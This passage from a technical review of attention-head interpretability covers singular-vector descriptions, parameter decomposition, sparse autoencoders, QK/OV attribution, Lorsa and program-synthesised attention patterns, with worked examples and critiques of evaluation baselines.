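*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found a related problem in comparisons between heads. The usual weight-based measure of whether one head feeds another gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few directions can determine the result. The study's measure uses only the directions. Across pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among the pairs that either measure put in its top 3%, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is expected, because selecting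 extreme cases lowers any correlation. In a two-layer model, the direction-only measure clearly picked out the links from both previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the usual measure gave only one of those links a high score.

### Automatic descriptions of singular vectors

If singular vectors behave like features, the tools for describing features should work on them. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, applied such tools to the singular vectors of all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. They describe a head as a channel that its singular vectors open and close. The head moves information from a source token to another token when the two match a pair of q and k directions and the source also has a component along a v direction with a sizeable singular value.

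They took the top three singular vectors of each kind and treated the two ends of each direction separately. For each end, they scanned 5 million tokens of the Pile, collected the 16 examples with the highest activation, and had a language model write a description. To score the description, they had a model use it to predict which of 28 new examples activate the direction, with 8 that did and 20 that did not. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted activations that are real and recall R is the share of real activations that the model predicts.

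Different directions in the same head had different meanings. In head 11.25, the second q direction was described as "words related to celebrating cultural or religious festivals" (F1 0.96), and its partner k direction covered months, holidays and seasonal events (F1 1.00). The first q direction covered phrases such as "from" followed by a place (F1 0.85), and the first k direction covered "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations like NY (F1 0.67). A researcher who found only the holiday behaviour might have named the whole head after it. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise assigned distinct subfunctions to the singular directions of one head, and changed a model's predictions of gendered pronouns by scaling and swapping OV directions.

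Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the F1 of random predictions. With 8 positive examples out of 28, however, predicting by coin toss would score about 0.36, and always predicting activation would score 0.44. Scores above 0.9 are far above all of these baselines, but middling scores are less impressive than they look next to 0.143. Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these have abstract functions that descriptions of literal text can't capture, but the directions could also lack a single meaning.

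One experiment tested whether a pair of singular vectors affects attention by setting the second singular value of W_QK in head 11.25 to zero. In a text that mentions Halloween, this weakened the head's strong attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", so the pair contributes to the attention score in that text. The experiment didn't measure whether the model's predictions changed or how often the pair matters in other texts.

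Other evidence suggests that the top pair captures only a little of a head's behaviour. Cho and colleagues compared heads by their first q and k directions and by their attention on 256 sentences from the Pile. Heads with similar directions tended to have similar attention patterns, but the correlation was slight. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because layers represent information in different coordinates. The matrix they decomposed also leaves out Llama's rotary position embeddings, which may have weakened the correlation. However, Franco and colleagues found alignment in a toy model with rotary embeddings, using the same unrotated matrix.

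### High scores on untrained models

A high F1 doesn't show that a direction matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They generated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and tested how well a language model could use the descriptions to recognise activating tokens. The scores for trained and random weights were similar in the larger models but further apart in the smallest ones.

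The scores fell nearly to chance in a control that replaced a token's embedding with fresh random noise at each occurrence. The descriptions therefore matched real patterns, but much of that structure was already in the text. A random network gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "London" even if the network has learned nothing about London. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

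Heap and colleagues' result shows that random guessing is the wrong baseline, but they tested autoencoder features, so it doesn't show that descriptions of singular vectors are meaningless. A better baseline would be the F1 of random directions put through the same process, or of singular vectors rotated as Franco and colleagues rotated theirs. Such a baseline could be high, since annotators in the BERT study found patterns in most random directions. Cho and colleagues accept that high scores prove little, and rest their case on the singular vectors' role in the weights and on the ablation. That role is a mathematical fact about every head's matrix, so of the two, only the ablation helps show whether a description is right.

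The descriptions are also written separately for q and k directions. A token can extend far along a q direction, but the pair has no effect unless an earlier token extends along the partner k direction. The top examples for q therefore include many where the pair has no effect, and a description can fit them perfectly without specifying when the head acts.

### Learning components from weights and data

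SVD uses no information about which inputs occur or what later layers do with the result, and it can't return more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition removes both limits by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. These components can overlap, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Training chooses them so that the model needs only a few at any position in a text.

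*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on text, and have a small helper network give every component an importance between 0 and 1 at each position.
2. Scale the components down. One with importance 1 must stay intact, while one with importance 0 may take any strength from none to full.
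3. Measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered model, for random strengths and for strengths chosen to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the components and the helper network to reduce this divergence, with penalties for marking many components as important and for components that are important too often.

The third step is strict because components can cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only deleted all the unimportant components together could discard them. VPD also tries other combinations, and removing just one of the two shifts the logit by 2, so both have to count as important.

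Importance also has to depend on context. In an earlier version of the method, the helper network took only the current position as input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that this can force the helper to assign the same importance to two occurrences of a word like "bank" when only one matters for the output. The paper therefore adds a small attention network to the helper.

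In the four-layer model, about 10,000 components remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. Raising the number available from half to four times the standard amount barely changed the number in use, which suggests that the method doesn't simply use as many components as it is given.

### How well the components reproduce the model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the whole model's loss when components replace all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices at once. It also converts each loss into the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

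| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important components, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the components closely reproduce the weights. The sparse account, which uses only the components marked as important, is much less accurate. It predicts text about as well as the original model did an eighth of the way through training or earlier. Deliberately choosing harmful strengths for the components marked as unimportant makes the predictions even worse. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths and 25.3 after 160 steps. Some components marked as unimportant therefore matter in combination, although such combinations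 may never arise on real text.

VPD's components are harder to interpret in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four examples that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the one that doesn't. It was right 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for random guessing.

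Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns a sparse set of features from the residual stream and ties each weight component to one feature, so the component is active exactly when the feature is. The components are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, which is a more direct training signal than the model's final predictions.

These scores partly reflect how ASPD works. The intruder test measures whether the texts that activate a component have something in common. In ASPD, the features determine which texts those are, so a component could score well because its features are good, even if its weights are poorly chosen. Cao and colleagues therefore also trained a separate autoencoder on each matrix's output. In all three models, the output feature that a component affected most had a similar meaning to the component more often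 than in random pairings. Removing selected ASPD components from the Qwen matrix also changed the intended output feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as much as removing random components did. The corresponding figure for VPD was 0.9.

ASPD gives up some of VPD's guarantees in return. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand removal in arbitrary combinations. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and found mixed or harmful effects. The Qwen matrix was the only attention matrix in the comparison.

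A separate decomposition covers all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. In head 5.5, which the IOI circuit uses for induction, ASPD produced a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern on IOI prompts. But the pair leaves out part of the rule, because the head has to find the token after a specific name, such as "John", while the key component responds to the token after any name.

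### Components that span several heads

Most of VPD's query and key components have some weight in every head. Ablations in layer 1 of the four-layer model give stronger evidence that one component can serve several heads.

Head 1.1 of this model is a typical previous-token head, putting about 60% of its attention on the token before. Most other heads in the layer also attend somewhat to recent tokens. The same two components, one for queries and one for keys, seem to produce this pattern in all of these heads. Both are important at more than 96% of positions, and they match most strongly at short distances. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no visible effect on this behaviour.

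The method is biased towards components that serve several heads, because it penalises the number of important components, and one that serves six heads is penalised less than six that serve one each. But a query component reads a single direction from the residual stream, so it can serve several heads only if they all use that direction. The heads' OV circuits overlapped little more than random matrices would, so the heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but move different information.

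In another, more local behaviour, one query component is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It matches two key components, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Almost all of this matching happens in head 1.3, with a smaller amount in head 1.5. The match for "it" is cruder than a grammatical rule, because the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

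If a head contained only that query direction and its two key directions, W_QK would have rank one, and SVD would return a single pair whose k direction mixed "it" with "there". VPD can separate the two because they are important on different texts. For the previous-token behaviour, SVD of head 1.1 could recover its preference for recent tokens, but because it describes only that head, it would not show that removing the same query component also disrupts the neighbouring heads.

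## Describing a head by learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the vectors that heads output on ordinary text into learned features, whereas singular value decomposition and parameter decomposition split up a head's matrices. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature to work out what it represents, and can then describe a head by the features it writes.

### From a layer's features to a head's

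*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* trained an SAE on each of GPT-2 Small's 12 attention layers. The input is the output of all 12 heads in the layer, side by side, before the output matrix mixes them. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so the combined vector z has 768. The SAE approximates it as

z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length one), fᵢ is the strength of the feature's activation, which is never negative, and b is a constant.

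The first 64 coordinates of dᵢ belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. The lengths of these slices give an estimate of how much of the feature comes from each head:

share of head k in feature i = length of slice k of dᵢ ÷ sum of the lengths of all slices of dᵢ

In this example, a layer has two heads with two coordinates each.

| Feature | Direction | Slice lengths | Share of head 0 | Share of head 1 |
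|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| B | (0.48, 0.36, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| C | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

To describe a head, the researchers rank the layer's features by that head's share and read the top ten. Head 0's list would start with A, and head 1's with C.

These shares come from the SAE's weights, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens can still rank first on a head's list. The study therefore also uses a second measure, direct feature attribution, which is based on activations. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a feature's activation is, up to a constant, a sum of one term per head. Each head's term is a sum over source positions, weighted by attention, so a researcher can see which head activated a feature and which earlier token the information came from.

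In a two-layer model, for example, one feature is active on "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier, and it raises the logit of "board". A single induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variance in this feature's activation. This head had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction on one particular token, compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head had a small share. The shares therefore identify the right features, at least for this head, but a single behaviour of the head is spread across hundreds of dictionary entries.

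In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at each position, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's approximation avoided 76% to 99% of the rise in loss that zero ablation of the layer causes. Zero ablation tends to do extra damage, so this comparison makes the SAE look better than it is. On IOI prompts, the approximations worked well for layers 1 to 6 but had noticeable errors in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards. The researchers found a recognisable meaning in about 80% of the features they sampled.

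They trained the SAE on whole layers so that it could find features that several heads write together. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead decomposes the output of individual heads, as a basis for written rules.

### A survey of all 144 heads

The same study used the top-ten lists to describe every head in GPT-2 Small. In the first few layers, the features mostly concern single tokens and short phrases. They become more abstract towards the middle of the model. For instance, head 7.9's features relate to reasoning and justification, with phrases such as "just because" and "for which". In the last layer, many features make grammatical adjustments.

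An annotator judged whether each head's ten features had something in common:

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All but one or two related | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Several unrelated kinds | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads in the top row may each have a single role. One of them, head 8.1, seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text. The study concludes that over 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the top row. If the eight heads that have one or two exceptions were also counted as having a single role, the figure would be 85%.

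To check one case without the SAE, the researchers chose head 10.2, whose top features included copying digits and completing web addresses. They wrote synthetic prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer, so this head has at least two roles.

The researchers call the survey a rough heuristic because it uses only ten features, ranks them by an imperfect proxy, and can miss roles hidden by a head's most prominent one. They therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single role, but one unrelated feature as enough to rule that out. By this reasoning, 90% is a lower bound.

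That only follows if the annotator recognises related features as related. All ten of head 5.10's features respond to some topic and raise the logits of words associated with it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers say it could also be a general "context" head. The share of heads counted as polysemantic therefore depends on how broadly a role is defined, much as Oskin's count of single-function heads depended on how finely the categories divided attention. The survey also doesn't measure how much of a head's effect on predictions its ten features account for.

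### Two induction heads in the same layer

GPT-2 Small has two seemingly redundant induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, but their top features suggested a difference. Head 5.1's top features were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in A B C … A B, where C comes next. The researchers called this long-prefix induction. Head 5.5's features were active even when only one token matched.

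The usual induction test could not have revealed this because it repeats a long random sequence. Nearly every position in the second copy follows several matching tokens, so a head that needs a long match scores as well as one that doesn't.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested the hypothesis in three ways that don't involve the SAE:

- **Synthetic data.** In random sequences with matches of controlled length, head 5.1's average attention to the correct token rose from below 0.3 for a single matching token to above 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5 was already at about 0.7 with one.
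- **Training text.** The researchers took a random sample and kept the places where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to some token other than the first. Head 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction there, and head 5.5 was mostly doing induction from a single token.
- **Corrupted prefixes.** In real examples of long-prefix induction, they replaced the second matching token to the left with a random one. Head 5.1's induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

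The corruption experiment is the most convincing, because changing one token in natural text nearly switches off one head. The sample of training text shows that the distinction also appears outside artificial sequences. However, the sample excludes places where the heads attend weakly, and it measures attention but not the effect on predictions.

The features also helped explain what these heads contribute to IOI. Wang and colleagues had found that later heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John". In the SAE study, the three layer 5 features that mattered most for the answer were all active on repeated names, but differed by whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". The researchers then replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler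 text but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 44%. The pointer therefore seems to encode which side of "and" the name first appeared on, more than its distance or its place in the sentence.

### Writing an attention score as pairs of features

Features of a layer's output don't explain why a head attends where it does. For that, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features of the residual stream that the head reads. Suppose that an SAE approximates the stream at the current position i and at a source position j as

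xᵢ = Σₛ αₛ uₛ + b + εᵢ

xⱼ = Σₜ βₜ uₜ + b + εⱼ

where each u is a feature's direction, α and β are the activations at the two positions, b is a constant and ε is what the SAE failed to capture. Multiplying out the attention score, before the division by √d, gives

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = Σₛ Σₜ αₛ βₜ (uₛᵀ W_QK uₜ) + terms that involve b or ε

This is called QK attribution. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, and the activations determine how much it matters in this one. A researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

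The following invented example has two active features at each position and leaves out b and ε. The number in brackets is uₛᵀ W_QK uₜ.

| | Key: "token after Mary", activation 3 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × (1) = 6 | 2 × 2 × (0) = 0 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × (0.1) = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × (1.5) = 3 |

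The score is 9.3, and almost all of it comes from two of the four pairs. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Haiku 3.5. Their prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The two strong interactions work independently, so one pair of matched directions couldn't reproduce them.

OV attribution does the same for what the head writes. The head's contribution from a feature t at the source to a feature r at the current position is

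aᵢⱼ βₜ αᵣ (uᵣᵀ W_OV uₜ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and αᵣ is the activation of feature r. Comparing this quantity across heads shows which of them carried the information, and QK attribution can then explain why those heads attended there.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* had already applied a version of QK attribution to one route through the IOI circuit, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in that route's attention scores over 100 prompts. When "John" was the second name in the sentence, these pairs lowered the name mover's attention to "John", as the label "S-inhibition" implies. But when "Mary" was second, they raised its attention to "Mary", which the label doesn't describe.

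An attribution remains a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the features. Kamath and colleagues did this using a question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores in the first group and lowered them in the second, while pairs of "red" and "banana" features had the opposite effect. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded differently to correct and incorrect sums, which suggests that their role extends beyond colours.

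QK attribution has several limits. A pair of features can contribute to the score without affecting attention, as when it adds 5 to the score of every source. Kamath and colleagues can look for such cases by inspecting the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Franco and colleagues partly solved this problem by subtracting the average score of the other tokens. In models with rotary embeddings, the score also depends on position information that isn't in the residual stream. Terms with ε have no description.

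### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues used both kinds of attribution in HeadVis, with a dictionary of 10 million features. For one of the heads they examined in Claude Haiku 3.5, the strongest examples included clear cases of ordinary induction. But in a poem, the head also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

In ordinary induction, the largest QK term would pair "the current token is X" with "the token before this was X". Here, the query feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV term paired "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break", as in literal copying. The head therefore follows the usual induction rule but matches sounds as well as tokens. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction.

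They found other heads that match opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, or words across languages. Literal induction was more common in early layers, and fuzzier forms in middle layers. The standard induction score misses the fuzzy cases because it counts only identical tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a related type, concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases instead of single tokens and are responsible for tasks such as translating words.

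The attribution for "gleam" explains one attention weight in one text. It shows that literal induction is too narrow a label for the head, but Luger and colleagues don't report how much of the head's attention or effect on ordinary text is fuzzy induction.

### A broad role without a testable description

Another head in the same model helps answer multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues traced the mechanism on a question about the year World War II ended, with three years labelled A, B and C. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945, and the heads involved matched it with a query feature that was active when the model was about to give a multiple-choice answer. The heads then copied 1945's label, "B", to the output. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the right answer and added it to a wrong one.

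When Luger and colleagues examined such an answer selection head on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question, as expected given how rare these questions are in the corpus. In the examples they analysed, the OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended position. The QK circuit matched a sign that the model was about to produce certain content with that content, which the model had marked as relevant. One of the texts involved classifying sentiment, and another involved a dialogue between two speakers.

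The features were different each time, so the head could have one general role or many similar ones. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in nearly the same direction after the same multiplication. Two features can be perpendicular in the residual stream and still produce the same key. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a key matrix that keeps only the first coordinate turns both into 1. The nearest features all seemed to mark relevant content of some kind and were not specific to multiple choice. For the line width head's year behaviour, by contrast, the nearest features were all about years.

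This is suggestive, but a head's keys have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many of the 10 million features must end up close together whatever the head does. The evidence is that neighbouring features share a theme, and whether they do is a matter of judgement when the theme is as broad as relevance. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to check against the rest of the corpus. A rule such as "copies whatever is relevant" is hard to test because a reader can nearly always find some sense in which an attended token was relevant.

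### Whether a head is the right unit

A head may be impossible to describe briefly because it isn't a natural unit. It could fail to be one in two ways, and even a better unit might be hard to describe.

A head may combine several unrelated roles, as the survey of GPT-2 Small suggests most do. Luger and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem for the model in a head than in a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. A head can write (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for line breaks, so later layers can tell them apart from its output alone.

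The other possibility is attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes one reason a model might need it. As token tables show, one head can't help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also promoting "keep … in bay". Two heads could handle one phrase each, but when there are more phrases than heads, the model needs another solution, such as using combinations of heads.

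Suppose that one head writes (1, 0) when it attends fully to "keep" and another writes (0, 1). Only the first head attends to "keep" from "in", only the second does from "at", and both do from "on", each with a weight of 0.7. The layer then writes (1, 0) at "in", (0, 1) at "at" and (0.7, 0.7) at "on". Later layers can use (0.7, 0.7) to predict "track" in "keep … on track". Anyone who studied either head alone would see it attend to "keep" from two different words, but would not find the direction that stands for "track".

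Researchers disagree about whether this happens in real models. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer in which each learned feature moves information using a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked less coherent. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. They also trained SAEs on the value vectors of two layers, separately and together. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features, which they read as evidence that behaviours span layers too.

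Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later wrote that they were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together, and that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two positions are compatible. If two induction heads in different layers often copy the same token, one shared feature describes them more briefly than two separate ones, even though each head makes sense alone. Better compression therefore shows that the heads' functions overlap, but it doesn't show that studying heads one at a time misses behaviours.

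The remaining difficulty is rank. A head that can copy any word needs many output directions, because it must be able to write each word. Matching may also need many directions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from pairs, each made of one query direction and one key direction, but couldn't reach reasonable accuracy with few active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. The team suspects that such pairs are too simple, though poor training could also explain the result. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look instead for interpretable components of the query–key space with a few dimensions each. Luger and colleagues think most units might need only two to six dimensions, but that some could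 need nearly as many as a whole head. Few researchers have experience interpreting units that large.

### Learned units in place of heads

Several methods replace a layer's heads with a much larger set of simpler units. The methods all give each unit a single output direction and differ mainly in how they treat attention.

An attention-output SAE, such as those in the GPT-2 Small survey, works on the output of attention. It can separate the roles of a polysemantic head, because different roles write in different directions, and it can combine a behaviour shared by several heads into one feature. In the two-layer model, for example, three heads each contributed substantially to a feature for questions that begin with "Which". But the SAE doesn't explain where the heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues add that it shows only the position where information arrives, and that the heads responsible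 for a feature can change from prompt to prompt. They found these SAEs moderately useful for tracing computations, but less so than they had expected.

The replacements that Jermyn and colleagues used to test for superposition are multi-token transcoders. Each feature f has an encoder that measures its activation e_f(xⱼ) at a source position, a fixed set of head loadings ℓ, and an output direction d_f. The layer's output is then approximately

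outputᵢ = Σ_f d_f Σⱼ (Σₕ ℓ_fh aʰᵢⱼ) e_f(xⱼ)

where aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight in head h of the original model. If a feature has loadings of 0.5 on two heads that give a source 0.8 and 0.2 of their attention, half of its activation at that source reaches the current position.

In an 18-layer model, many of the transcoder's 100,000 features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Jermyn and colleagues also grouped features by their head loadings, on the theory that features with the same loadings are parts of one larger behaviour. The groups came in all sizes, whereas two distinct kinds of behaviour, simple associations and wholesale copying, should have produced only small and large groups. The main drawback is that the transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, so it can show what moves and between which positions,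 but not why the model attends there.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced, learns its own attention patterns. Each unit reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_v · xⱼ), and the unit writes zᵢ w_o

Only the units with the largest z at each position contribute to the output. He et al. replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time.

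GPT-4o described units from Lorsa and from SAEs of the same size, then predicted the units' activations or attention from those descriptions. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa's units included separate ones for succession and acronyms, two behaviours that *Successor Heads* had found together in one head of a larger Pythia model.

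In Llama-3.1 8B, six units carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the last position. One unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The other three units respond when the second number ends in 2, is between 55 and 99, and is between 38 and 63, respectively, which leaves only 62. Each unit has a simple description, though none identifies a number by itself.

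He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads each unit draws on in Pythia-160M by counting the fewest heads that supply 90% of its output. About half of the units came from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share that spans several heads at about 25%.) These counts don't settle the dispute over superposition. For example, one unit that predicts "you" by induction comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, but both are recognisable induction heads.

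Lorsa's attention is only partly simpler than the original. Each unit has one output direction, but its rule for attending can still be complicated, because He et al. had to give the QK circuits at least as many dimensions as the original heads have. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 units share one circuit. For Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* helps explain these rules by listing the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

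The approximation is also incomplete. When He and colleagues compared training set-ups, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and its errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layer. Most of Lorsa's units were never active. He and colleagues also failed to find units in different layers that work together as previous-token and induction heads do. The 11% can't be compared with the 76.9% for head 10.7, because it measures how well Lorsa reproduces a vector, and a small error in a vector can have a large effect on predictions.

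Luger and colleagues object that single output directions split up behaviours that belong together. For example, the units listed by He and colleagues include separate ones for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian text. A reader who saw only these units might miss that they all follow the same rule, which is to copy whatever came after the current token the last time it appeared.

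### The case for studying heads anyway

Luger and colleagues expect the right unit to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps with fewer dimensions or a different rule for dividing up attention. Nobody yet knows how to find such units reliably, so they treat heads as a stand-in that is harder to interpret but available now. Heads also have the practical advantage of being parts of the model, so a researcher can remove one and measure exactly what changes. Learned units make up an approximation of the model, and they don't cover whatever it leaves out.

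Researchers can also use well-understood heads to test methods meant to replace them. Luger and colleagues suggest applying SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa to a few early heads whose behaviour is already clear. They also propose splitting the line width head into three heads, one for each of its behaviours, and checking whether together they reproduce the original's output. For the answer selection head, the corresponding task is to find one description that holds across the whole corpus.

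## Replacing attention patterns with programs and rules

A program that describes an attention head turns any text into a definite attention pattern, so nobody has to judge whether it fits a given example, as they would with a description such as "copies whatever is relevant". Researchers can run the model with that pattern in place of the head's own and see how much the model's predictions change. In a related approach, researchers write a head's behaviour as explicit rules that predict when it will activate a given feature.

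### From recorded attention to Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write a program for every head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on random texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record each head's attention.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them with the tokens they connect.
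3. Give the list to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and ask for Python functions that take a text and return an attention pattern. The functions can call standard language tools, such as a grammatical parser.
4. Score each function against the real attention, giving zero to any that fails to run.
5. Show Claude the texts where the top function scored best and worst, and ask for one revision.
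6. Keep whichever version scores higher on stories that Claude has not seen.

The final library has 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150, or nine cents a head.

*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives a few short examples of such programs. One parses the sentence, links each word in both directions to the words that depend on it grammatically, and divides the word's attention equally among them. The code counts each word as one token, so it puts attention in the wrong place after any word that the tokenizer splits. A reader can find this error in the code, but a prose description such as "attends to grammatically related words" would have hidden it.

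### Scoring the overlap

The programs' score is intersection over union (IoU). For a real pattern a and a program's pattern p,

IoU = Σ min(aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a row of real attention is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.54, even though the program chose the right token.

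Each row sums to one in both patterns, so the score depends only on m, the average share of attention that the two patterns have in common:

IoU = m / (2 − m)

If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, a one-line program that always attends there scores 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. Attention sinks therefore raise the average score without showing what the heads do when they attend to other tokens.

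Suppose a head is inactive at nine positions out of ten, where it puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token. At the tenth position, it puts 0.9 on a name and 0.1 on the first token. The one-line program, which always attends to the first token, matches 9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 8.65 of the ten units of attention. It scores 8.65/11.35 = 0.76 even though it misses the only position where the head is active.

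Sinks in real models are strong enough that the one-line program would score about 0.40 or more, averaged over heads, at the average of 57% that Vig and Belinkov measured for the first token in GPT-2 Small. The study doesn't include this program among its baselines, which attend to a random token at each position, to the same random token throughout, or evenly to all tokens.

The next table gives the mean score of the best program for each head. The last column converts the score to m.

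| Model | Heads | Mean IoU | Equivalent shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 69% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 85% |
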